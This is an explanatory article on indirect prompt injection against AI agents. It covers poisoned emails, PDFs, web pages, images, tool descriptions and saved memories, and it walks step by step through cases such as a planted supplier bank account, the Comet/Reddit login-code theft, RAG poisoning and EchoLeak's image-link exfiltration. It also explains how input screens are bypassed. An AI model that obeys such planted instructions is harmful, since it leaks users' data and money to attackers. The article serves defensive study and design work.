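# Poisoned web pages, files, images and memories that reach an AI agent after its first prompt has been checked

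## Why checking the first prompt is not enough

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something an AI agent will read later, such as a web page, an email, a file or an image. The agent then reads those instructions while working on an ordinary user's request. Checking the request doesn't stop the attack, because the request itself is harmless. The attack works because language models process trusted and untrusted text in the same way. It matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents read a great deal and can act on what they read.

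### How an agent takes in text

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text and, in many models, pieces of images) and continues it. On its own it can only write. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and reads their results until a task is done. The programmer Simon Willison describes this loop in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). The model writes a request for an action, such as a search or a file read. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model runs again.

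A model's context is everything it receives when it produces its next output, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the tool results so far. Some of it comes from retrieval, which means fetching material into the context while the agent works. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that at first hold only file paths and web links, then load the contents when needed. So when the user submits a request, nobody knows what the context will contain ten minutes later. Many agents also have a memory store, which holds records that the agent keeps after a session ends and can load into later ones.

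Some of this material comes from people who have no authority to direct the agent. Outside content is anything in the context that neither the developer nor the user wrote for this request. Poisoned content is outside content that an attacker has prepared to change what the agent does or treats as true. The trust boundary separates material whose author may give the agent orders from material whose author may not. An entry point is any place where outside content crosses that boundary into the context or stored memory.

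A screen uses rules or a model to check content, then passes, alters, flags or blocks it. Vendors mostly call this a "guardrail". *guardscope* (2026) lists several such toolkits, including NeMo Guardrails, which runs developer-defined checks around the model call, and Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text. An input screen checks only the user's prompt.

### The supplier emails

A user who does the purchasing for a small firm asks an assistant to summarise the week's supplier emails and update the budget. The developer has installed only an input screen. Somewhere in the material the assistant will read, an attacker has planted a false bank account number for a paper supplier, with wording meant to make the assistant save it.

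1. The prompt arrives. The input screen inspects it and passes it, correctly.
2. The assistant calls its mail tool and reads an email. Anyone who knows the address could have sent it. The mail server may have looked for spam and viruses, but no screen has inspected the text for its effect on a language model.
3. The assistant opens an attached PDF. The harness extracts the text, which can include text that a person looking at the page would never see. No screen inspects it.
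4. The assistant follows a link in the PDF to a page of "current terms". The author of the PDF has now chosen what the assistant reads next. No screen inspects the page.
5. The assistant looks at an invoice image. No screen inspects it, and one that reads only text would have found nothing to read, since the words are pixels.
6. The assistant updates the budget and saves a note that the supplier has changed banks. No screen inspects the note. The harness also stores it without provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and who could have written it.
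7. Three weeks later the user asks for a draft of the month's payments. The input screen inspects this new prompt and passes it, again correctly. The harness loads the note, uninspected, and the draft sends the supplier's money to the attacker.

The screen ran twice and was correct both times. A better classifier there would have changed nothing, because the poisoned content never passed through it. By step 7, the context no longer contains the original email, PDF, page or image, only a short, plausible sentence in the assistant's own words. That sentence contains a false fact but no command, so even a screen that looks for suspicious commands could check it and let it through.

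A developer can easily end up with this arrangement. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run on the initial user input, and only for the first agent in a workflow, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. If the assistant hands the PDF to a second agent, that agent gets no input check. By default the guardrail also runs alongside the model, so tools may already have acted by the time it detects a problem. The toolkit also offers tool guardrails, which can inspect the result of a call and replace it before the model reads it. These could cover steps 2 to 5, but only for function tools that the developer defines, not for hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer or a command shell. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers who need a check on every custom tool call to put validation next to the tool.

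### Why the model cannot sort orders from data

This matters because the model can't be relied on to treat the PDF as something to read and the user's request as something to do. The harness wraps each part of the context in a role tag that marks it as developer instructions, a user request, a tool result and so on. A properly built harness stops outsiders from forging these tags, but the model may still follow instructions in text tagged as a tool result. Training gives it only a tendency to follow user text and treat tool results as information, and that tendency operates inside the same computation that reads the words. No rule in the software prevents a sentence in a tool result from steering the next output as strongly as the user's own sentence.

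*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that role tags had little effect on how a model internally represented the role of a text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in an open model, gpt-oss-20b. Text written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. Text that sounded like a user's request but sat inside a tool result, as in the supplier emails, registered mostly as user text.

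Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested ignored a plain fake user command on a web page, but the same command usually succeeded once the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style. They argue that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks, which is less useful than recognising where text came from, because a new attack doesn't resemble anything in the training data. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, also rose with the confusion the classifier found, from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

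Developers often put outside content between delimiters and warn the model not to obey it. This helps, but the delimiters and the warning are also text that the model has to interpret. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says they are not a hard security boundary.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL in place of a name, and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer first sends the command with blanks in it, and the database works out its structure. The visitor's text arrives separately and can only fill a blank, so the database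 never interprets it as a command.

The supplier emails also mix the attacker's text with the user's instructions, but David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from a single sequence that contains both the user's request and the email. The request is never fixed at an earlier stage, so the email can still alter it.

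Another difficulty is that an agent often needs outside content to influence its work. A database can store a customer's name without the name affecting anything else it does, but an assistant has to let an email shape the summary it writes or change the numbers in a budget it updates. Sometimes it should even follow instructions it finds in outside content, for instance when the user asks it to fill in a supplier's form as the form directs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that agents often need to take on new instructions partway through a task. Blocking all influence from outside content would make the agent useless, so a defence has to limit what kind of influence the content has, which is much harder to specify than a blank in a query.

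Some researchers are trying to build a separation between instructions and data into the model itself. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "transfer" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or it came from a stranger's PDF. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens so that they differ from those of the same tokens in instructions. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. But the rotation only makes the difference easier to detect. The model still has to learn to act on it, so the separation is much weaker than in a parameterised query.

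### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the person typing the prompt tries to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a customer-service bot reveal them. The attacker is the user, so an input screen at least checks the text that contains the attack. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it.

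Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its training taught it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The word describes what the attacker wants, while "direct" and "indirect" describe how the attack reaches the model, so a jailbreak can be either. The difference matters when choosing a screen, because a classifier trained on jailbreaks looks for harmful requests. It may miss a request to save a supplier's new bank details, which is a problem only because an attacker made it.

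### Where the indirect form comes from

People were discussing prompt injection by 2022, mostly as something users did to chatbots. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are placed in content the model reads. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. The chatbot followed instructions they put in HTML comments, which visitors to a page don't see. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed in a jailbreak prompt, but it followed such prompts when they were inside a page. Greshake and colleagues concluded that Microsoft seemed to be filtering the chat's input and output but not content from other sources.

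They also built a mock assistant on GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and memory, and several of their attacks on it match steps in the supplier example. A short instruction in one page made the model go and fetch a longer one from another. An email caused the assistant to send the same attack on to the user's contacts. In the memory test, the assistant saved part of an attack to its notes, and the researchers then reset it. It behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, at which point the attack took hold again. (The payload only made it talk like a pirate.)

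These demonstrations showed only that the attacks were possible. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates or plant anything on the public web, and their injections into the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot were much less effective inside larger programs. The models they tested are also long out of date, but any assistant with the same tools still has the same entry points.

### Inspecting at every crossing

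If poisoned content can arrive at any step, a natural response is to inspect content each time it crosses the trust boundary. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, placing checks on the user's query, the agent's choice of action, retrieved documents, tool output and the final response. They reason that an attacker who knows about one check will use a route that avoids it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also lists tool results and memory data among the inputs to validate. Some of these checks are already common. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that checks on user input and filters on tool responses are the most widely deployed defences, but that they do not deal with harm that appears outside the session they monitor, as it does in step 7.

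Adding checks improves safety only if the later ones catch attacks that the earlier ones miss. Suppose a planted sentence is checked when the PDF opens, when the assistant saves it in a note, and when the harness loads the note, and each check misses one attack in five. If the misses were independent, one attack in 125 would get past all three. But if all three checks use the same filter and the sentence looks the same to it each time, any attack that gets past the first check also gets past the others, and the rate is still one in five. Singh and colleagues prove this for filters that evaluate each item in isolation. Their own design avoids the problem by carrying a running assessment of risk from one checkpoint to the next.

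The rival view is that screens are too unreliable to count as a boundary, wherever they are placed. David C recommends building security mainly on fixed, non-AI limits to what the system can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The worry is adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises to get past a particular defence. The paper also recommends a check at every crossing, which security engineers call complete mediation, but it applies the check to the actions the agent requests. In the supplier example, a rule outside the model would refuse any payment to an account that a person had not approved, even if no one had noticed the poisoned PDF.

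## Listing every point where outside content reaches the model

A team that wants to check outside content wherever it reaches the model, or to limit what an agent can do afterwards, first needs to know where that content enters. Starting with what the model actually receives and tracing it back to its sources is more reliable than working from a system diagram. *Your RAG Corpus Trust Boundary Is Whoever Can Write to Its Sources*, a tianpan.co engineering blog post about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), notes that a diagram's box for public product reviews looks just like its box for internal documents, although strangers write the reviews.

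### From the context back to the writer

1. Run a set of ordinary tasks that between them use every tool, and have the harness log the complete input to every model call. The log must include whatever the harness adds by itself, such as tool descriptions and saved notes.
2. Mark every stretch of outside content in the log. Each one came in through an entry point.
3. Trace each stretch back to the people who could have written it. "The mail tool" is not an answer, because the tool only delivers the text. The answer is anyone who knows the address.
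4. Read the code and the tool settings for routes that the sample tasks never used, such as failed downloads and unusual attachment types.
5. For each entry point, record who can write to the source, the form in which content arrives, whether the system stores it, which screen sees it, and which tools and private data the agent can reach after reading it.
6. Put a harmless, unique phrase into each source, run a task, and search for the phrase in the model's input, the memory store and the logs of each screen. If it turns up in the model's input but in no screen's log, that route has no screen.

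The harness has to do this logging as the content arrives, because asking the agent afterwards is unreliable. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the model can't reliably determine which source a passage came from once text from several sources sits in one context.

The last item in step 5 usually takes the most work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that every tool declare its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level, and a team that has these declarations can mostly copy them. The item covers every tool the agent could call, including those the current task doesn't need, because an attacker can ask the agent to use any of them.

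### The supplier assistant's inventory

The assistant from the supplier example can search the mailbox, open attachments, fetch web pages, edit the budget, save notes and draft payments. "Full" in the last column means all of these.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Form on arrival | Stored? | Screen | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request (for comparison) | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | Typed text | For the session | Input screen | Full |
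| Email subject and body | Anyone who knows the address | Text, often converted from HTML | In the mailbox | Spam filter at most | Full |
| Sender's display name, attachment names | The sender | Short text fields | In the mailbox | None | Full |
| PDF attachment | The sender, or whoever made a file the sender passed on | Extracted text, including text a reader can't see | In the mailbox | Virus scan at most | Full |
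| Invoice image | As for the PDF | Pixels | In the mailbox | None | Full |
| Linked page of "current terms" | The site's operator and anyone who can post there | HTML converted to text | No | None | Full |
| Budget | The user, colleagues with edit access, the assistant | Cells and comments | Yes | None | Full |
| Error messages | Whoever runs the tool or server that failed | Text in a tool result | No | None | Full |
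| Tool descriptions | The developer, or the supplier of an added tool | Text loaded before the task starts | With the tool | None | Full |
| Reply from a second agent that reads PDFs | Whoever wrote the PDFs | Fluent prose | For the session | None | Full |
| The assistant's own summaries | Whoever wrote the material it summarised | Fluent prose | For the session | None | Full |
| Saved notes | Whoever wrote the material it had read before saving | Short sentences | Yes, across sessions | None | Full, in every later session |

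The last column hardly varies because the assistant has one context and one set of tools. An attacker who controls only an attachment's name can try to trigger the same tools as one who writes the whole email. Saved notes are the most worrying entry because the text remains after the task ends and appears to have been written by the assistant.

### Entry points that are easy to miss

Teams tend to overlook the labels on documents and other items. When the mail tool lists attachments, their names enter the context before the assistant has opened anything. Document properties, image captions and calendar titles can enter the same way. SecurityWeek reported that researchers hijacked coding agents on GitHub, the code-hosting site, through the titles of proposed code changes, comments and the text of issues (bug reports and requests). A screen that checks only the body of an item would have missed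 the titles.

Error messages that seem to come from the system can carry outside content, because the server that failed writes them, and that server may belong to a stranger. Ordinary content can also imitate an error. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, describes an issue whose text looked like an error from a failed attempt to read it and included advice on how to recover. The agent treated the error as real and tried to follow the advice.

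Tool descriptions are even easier to overlook because they arrive before any task begins. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) explains that each tool comes with a name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and an input schema that describes each parameter. This text goes into the context alongside the user's request. That is not a problem if the developer wrote it, but many agents now get tools, and the text that comes with them, from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

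To test whether the location of an instruction matters, Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, gave ten open-weight models the same malicious instructions in different places. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments. In the models trained mainly for agent work, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time when the instructions were in a tool's description and 6.7% of the time when they were in a tool's output. Nine of the ten models differed in the same direction. The tool connections were simulated, and newer models may behave differently, but the result makes sense because a model has to take guidance from tool descriptions to use tools. *Causality Laundering* (2026) ranks descriptions from outside suppliers as the least trustworthy text an agent receives, below even raw web content, but the models Syed and Yasaei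 tested gave descriptions much more weight than that ranking implies they should.

Replies from other agents and the agent's own summaries are also outside content when they derive from it. If a second agent reads a stranger's PDF and reports that a supplier has changed banks, the report is no more reliable than the PDF. *Causality Laundering* gives an item made from several sources the lowest trust level among them. A summary that draws on the user's request, the firm's budget and one unsolicited email therefore gets the email's trust level. This rule is inconvenient, because after an hour's work nearly everything the agent has written will have the lowest trust level. But relaxing it would let an attacker raise a sentence's trust level by getting the agent to repeat it.

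The label also has to last as long as the text. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) says that marks of untrusted origin must persist across sessions, but the supplier assistant's notes don't preserve them. The same paper warns that content can steer an agent's judgement without containing any instruction, so a source that supplies only facts, such as a price list, belongs in the inventory too.

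### Why trust should follow write access

An inventory should sort sources by who could have put content in them. Being on a well-known site or behind the user's login isn't enough to make content trustworthy, because a domain identifies only who runs the server and a login identifies only who is reading.

In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib described a test of the assistant built into Comet, Perplexity's browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. Their demonstration used a page on Reddit, a discussion site where anyone with an account can comment.

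1. An attacker posts a comment containing instructions and hides them behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A user opens the page and asks the assistant to summarise it. The request is harmless.
3. The assistant receives the comment along with the rest of the page and follows the instructions.
4. It opens the user's Perplexity account page, finds the email address there, and asks the site to send a one-time login code.
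5. It reads the code in the user's Gmail, where the user is already logged in.
6. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker can collect them and take over the account.

Reddit's servers worked normally. The user's logins made the attack worse because they gave the assistant access to the account page and the mailbox. The browser's same-origin policy stops code on one site from reading data on another, but it didn't prevent the attack because the assistant was moving between sites as the user. Perplexity made fixes, but Brave later found that they did not fully stop this kind of attack.

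*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public web and found that site operators had written 80.6% of the injections it detected. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had posted, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in user comments. Outsiders account for a larger share when the count is by site, because one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages. The injections on 106 of 285 sites came from someone other than the operator, and a list of trusted domains would not stop those.

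tianpan.co suggests asking of each source "do we trust everyone who can write this data" and planning for the worst of those people. For an internal wiki that means the least trustworthy employee, and for a support queue, any customer. This applies even to a collection of documents that a company owns and indexes itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the indexing software and document stores for such collections among the parts whose compromise would undermine the whole system. Protecting them keeps an intruder from altering the stored copy of a review, but the original reviewer could already have written anything.

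GitHub has built this idea into its tools for running agents on code projects. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks each item by its author's relation to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Code that maintainers have merged ranks highest, followed by content from owners and collaborators, then outside contributors, then people with no history on the project. The developer sets a minimum level, and the filter removes anything below it before the agent reads it. The filter doesn't check whether a comment looks malicious, so rewording an attack won't get it through.

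The filter does little for an agent that reads strangers' reports, because the developer has to lower the minimum to let those reports in. It also accepts anything from a maintainer's account, even after someone has stolen the account. According to GitHub's documentation, everything in a private project counts as approved, and no filter is on by default. That may be reasonable in a small team, but a private project can still contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's email that an employee pastes into an issue.

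A rule based on write access also depends on correctly identifying who can write. In the system RyotaK examined, only people with permission to change the project were supposed to be able to start the agent. The check exempted automated accounts, on the assumption that an administrator had installed them. But anyone could create such an account and use it to open an issue on a public project. Anthropic, which supplies the system, has since fixed the flaw.

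### How much outside content an agent reads

Suppose an agent reads 40 outside items per task, counting each email, attachment, web page and tool result as one item. An input screen checks only the user's prompt, so at 10,000 tasks a day it misses 400,000 outside items.

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages in a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one page in 124,000. If the agent's reading matched that crawl, the expected number of injected items would be

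400,000 ÷ 124,000 ≈ 3.2 a day.

A screen would have to flag those three injections without raising so many false alarms that people overlook them. A small firm that runs 20 tasks a day would process 800 items daily and encounter its first injection after about five months.

The figure may be too low or too high. The search looked for known phrases in text from an October 2025 crawl, so it missed unfamiliar wording, instructions inside images, most content behind logins, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. But at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections it found were in HTTP headers, fields that a server sends before the page itself and that many harnesses never pass to the model. A model may also read an injection without obeying it.

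A bigger problem is that the sum treats injections as chance events. Someone who wants to steal from the small firm will email it rather than put instructions on a random web page and wait five months. The chance that a given supplier email is poisoned may be close to zero for years, until one person starts sending a poisoned email every day, which costs almost nothing. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, describes an attack of this kind called EchoLeak, in which Microsoft 365 Copilot acted on instructions hidden in a single email.

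Even on the open web, the average obscures large differences between sites, because the 9,676 pages belonged to just 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the crawl. Most agents would never visit one of those hosts, but an agent that worked on one every day might meet injections constantly. The average therefore helps to estimate the background load on a screen, but it is a bad guide to which entry point to protect first. The columns on who can write and what the agent can reach are more useful for that choice. In the supplier example, they point to email, which the crawl didn't cover.

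### How an inventory goes wrong

The simplest failure is adding a connector, a packaged link to an outside service, without updating the list. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, in which 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning. A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it. In the tool-description attacks that Syed and Yasaei ran, the poisoned tool never executed, but its description got the model to misuse a legitimate tool. Installing a connector is therefore enough to create an entry point, and so is an update that changes its description. The connector also brings in content from new writers. GitHub Next requires a separate labelling rule for each new data source, because a rule based on GitHub's authors doesn't cover who can edit a ticket in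 another system.

Content can also change after a screen has checked it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The supplier's PDF might link to a page of terms that an attacker poisons after the screen checks the page but before the assistant opens it. Anyone with edit access could also poison a shared document after it passes a check on upload.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for gaps of this kind in 66 realistic tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, the agent read something in one step and relied on it in a later step, when it might have changed. This figure counts opportunities for attack, not actual attacks. Rewriting the users' requests to avoid the problem only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Joining the two steps into a single tool worked much better, cutting the average gap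 from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, but this helps only when the check and the use are neighbouring steps in one task, not when a document was screened a week before it is used.

For longer gaps between checking content and reading it, the harness can tie the result of a check to an exact version of the content. Jarmak (2026) applies this rule to code that agents write in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, where a changed version gets a new identity and needs a new check. For outside content, the harness can store a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, and compare it with the content's current hash just before the model reads the content. For web pages, it is easier to fetch the page once, screen that copy, and give the same copy to the model.

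The system RyotaK examined also had this gap. An attacker with permission to edit issues could wait for a trusted person to open one, then change the text before the agent fetched it. The agent treated the new text as trusted because the issue's original author was trusted. Anthropic's fix was to ignore anything edited after the event that started the agent. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* later described a way around this cutoff, in which the software took the cutoff time from the wrong person's action and let later content through.

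Conversion can cause a similar problem without anyone editing the source. A web page might contain white text on a white background, which a check of the page as a person would see it would miss. The harness then converts the page to plain text, which keeps the words but not the colours, so the hidden sentence reaches the model looking like any other.

Khodayari and colleagues measured how converting a web page to different formats affects whether a model follows injections in it. They took 100 injections from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise each page in several formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on HTML. The comparison makes HTML look slightly safer than it is, because about a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the model. But the rate was also 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the page, where only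 3.5% of runs failed, so long pages don't explain the whole difference. The researchers think the markup helps a model detect that text was hidden.

Screening should run on the text the model will receive, after the last conversion. Web pages and PDFs are also worth checking in their original form, because conversion removes any sign that a sentence was invisible to human readers.

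## Instructions hidden in web pages, messages and files

An attack using poisoned content works only if the agent retrieves the text into its context and the model then acts on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

The entry point determines how hard it is for an attacker to get the agent to retrieve their text. In the supplier example, the user asks for a summary of the week's emails, so the assistant opens all of them and the attacker only has to send one. A web page has to turn up in a search or sit behind a link that the agent follows. A document in a large collection has to compete with every other document for a few places in the context, but this competition doesn't protect the agent well.

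### Winning a place among millions of documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, software called a retriever converts each text in the collection into an embedding, in this case one list of numbers for the whole text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The retriever converts each question in the same way and passes the model the few texts whose lists are closest to the question's. Even in a collection of millions, a poisoned text only has to be closer to one question than the handful of legitimate texts on the same subject.

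Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add a few texts to the collection but can't read the rest of it or query the model. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI. Each poisoned text joins two parts. One resembles the question, so that the text is retrieved. The other supports the false answer strongly enough that the model would give it after reading only that part. The researchers wrote the parts separately because the two aims can conflict. For example, a text that only repeated the question would rank very high but wouldn't support the false answer.

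The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions when five poisoned texts per question were added to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. If the retriever passes five texts to the model, all five can be poisoned. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one poisoned text per question and still reported better results than the earlier attacks.

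The models tested in *PoisonedRAG* are old, and this kind of attack only works on questions the attacker has predicted. But many useful questions are easy to predict. For example, somebody at the small firm will eventually ask for the paper supplier's bank details. Zou and colleagues also tried to defend against the attack by rewording questions before retrieval and by flagging text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but neither was enough. The poisoned texts were ordinary prose that contained a false statement but no instructions for the model.

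### What people have planted on the web

Most injections on the public web are much cruder than that. Khodayari and colleagues searched the crawl used earlier to estimate how often an agent would meet an injection, as well as pages found through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-facing servers. Across all three sources, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

Researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, found 31,206 matches, and reviewed them, often in groups of near-identical ones. In the crawl alone, 15,785 of the 27,860 matches were other material, such as tutorials, documentation or news stories about prompt injection. Blocking pages based on these phrases alone would probably produce more false alarms than real detections.

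About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display: HTTP headers, code comments, metadata, and structured data meant for search engines. HTTP headers alone contained 7,887. If text hidden by styling is included, a visitor would not notice about 87% of the injections.

The wording was repetitive. After the researchers replaced variable details with placeholders, 54 templates covered 95% of the injections, and the most common one, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Some of this regularity comes from the method, because the researchers searched for known phrases and so found text that contains them. The templates are useful for judging what a simple filter could remove, but they are a poor guide to what a careful attacker would write.

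Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Demands for random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Orders not to copy the page or train a model on it |
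| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | Requests to include a telltale phrase in a form or job application |
| Overriding instructions, aim unclear | 2,632 | A general order to drop the current task |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Requests to praise a product, cite the page or favour a job candidate |
| Stealing data | 13 | Requests for hidden prompts or secret keys |

Many of these come from site owners who want to keep AI companies away from their writing, and some of the injections classed as "disruption" probably do too. An owner who tells every model to return random numbers may only want to make a scraped copy useless. Notices aimed at scrapers are still a problem for people running agents, because they can also disrupt an assistant that a customer has asked to summarise the page. The notices also tend to stay up. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained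 an injection.

### How page format changes compliance

In the summarising test from the previous section, models followed these injections more often in plain text than in HTML. Across all 5,200 runs, covering 13 models and four page formats, they followed the injection 81 times (1.6%).

The smallest models (up to 8 billion parameters) followed 8% of the injections in plain text, the highest rate. Larger models followed 2.4% to 3.4% in that format. Averaged over all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and between 0.2% and 1.1% for formats that keep the page's structure. Comparing those lower averages with the 8% exaggerates the effect of format. The 0.2% is for the raw server response, and a quarter of those runs failed outright, mostly because the response was too long for the model.

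These low rates are mildly reassuring about pranks, but they are weak evidence about plausible lies, since a model that declines to fill a summary with random numbers might still repeat a false bank account number. Developers also can't rely on the model to point out an injection. Closed models such as GPT-5.4 did so in 25.1% of runs, and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

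Simple conversion to plain text makes a hidden sentence look like any other. A better converter would lay the page out as a browser does and extract only the text a visitor would see, or at least label the rest as not displayed. The structured snapshot in the test came from a page that a browser had already rendered.

A converter that only drops elements marked as hidden would miss most of the concealed text. Khodayari and colleagues counted 281 injections that used those settings. Another 2,397 used text close in colour to its background, 1,860 had something else on top of them, 1,802 lay outside the visible area, and 1,358 used tiny type, with many injections combining several of these. Software can't detect most of them without working out the page's layout. (The colour count is probably somewhat high, because it uses a contrast threshold from accessibility guidelines that faint but legible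 text can also fail.)

Removing undisplayed text can also remove legitimate content that an agent may need, such as answers in a list of common questions that stay hidden until someone clicks, or descriptions of images for blind visitors. This is a reason to label such text instead of deleting it. No treatment of hidden text stops injections in plain view, and the researchers found 236 of those.

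### Looking for attackers on the open web

Two companies published searches for malicious injections in April 2026. For *AI threats in the wild*, Google searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages from Common Crawl, the public archive that Khodayari and colleagues also used. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the suspicious text fitted the surrounding page, and had people check the remaining results. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to get promoted in AI search, or attempts to turn agents away. A small number were meant to steal data and some to delete the user's files, though Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It found little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025.

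Google also found that detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten examples from live sites. A comment in one page's code contains full instructions for an agent to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, including which buttons to press. Metadata on another page directs agents to a donation link. A third page, apparently a personal blog, has a hidden request in its footer for AI systems to credit the author and mention cows.

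These numbers can't be compared directly. The 15,387 includes every instruction to an AI system confirmed by the academic search, even notices from site owners who only want AI systems to leave them alone. Google's 32% is the growth in a much smaller set of malicious instructions, and Forcepoint's ten are examples its researchers chose from the company's monitoring. None of the three reports counts agents taken over by an injection on a live page.

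Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using injection to cause harm, and that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. Google describes mostly individual authors running experiments and playing jokes. Google's interpretation fits the evidence better, because Sewani doesn't show any agent carrying out one of the ten instructions, and site owners copying a popular joke from each other would also explain the similar wording.

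*Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. The page used a fake discount and fake customer comments to sell the glasses, so its author had a clear reason to want the hidden text to work. Unit 42 knew of no deployed AI reviewer that such text had fooled.

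### EchoLeak: one email and a company's private data

An attacker targeting a particular victim can send a message instead of using the open web. The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving material from their emails and the company's documents. The security firm Aim Labs found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak some of that material.

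1. The attacker emails an employee. The employee doesn't have to open the message or click on anything.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email because part of it seems relevant. To make this likely, Aim Labs used a long email, or several emails, covering many subjects that an employee might ask about. They called this "RAG spraying".
3. The email's text enters the same context as the company's private material, and Copilot follows the instructions in it to pick out sensitive information.
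4. Copilot writes the information into a web address in its answer. When software requests that address, the information reaches the attacker's server.

Step 2 is the retrieval condition again. The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask, so the email covers as many likely questions as possible.

Step 4 sends the data out. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), Willison points out that researchers had already found a dozen products vulnerable to attacks that put stolen data into the address of a link. Normally the user has to click the link. EchoLeak needed no click because an answer can also include an image, and software that displays an image requests its address automatically. Willison traces all of these attacks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

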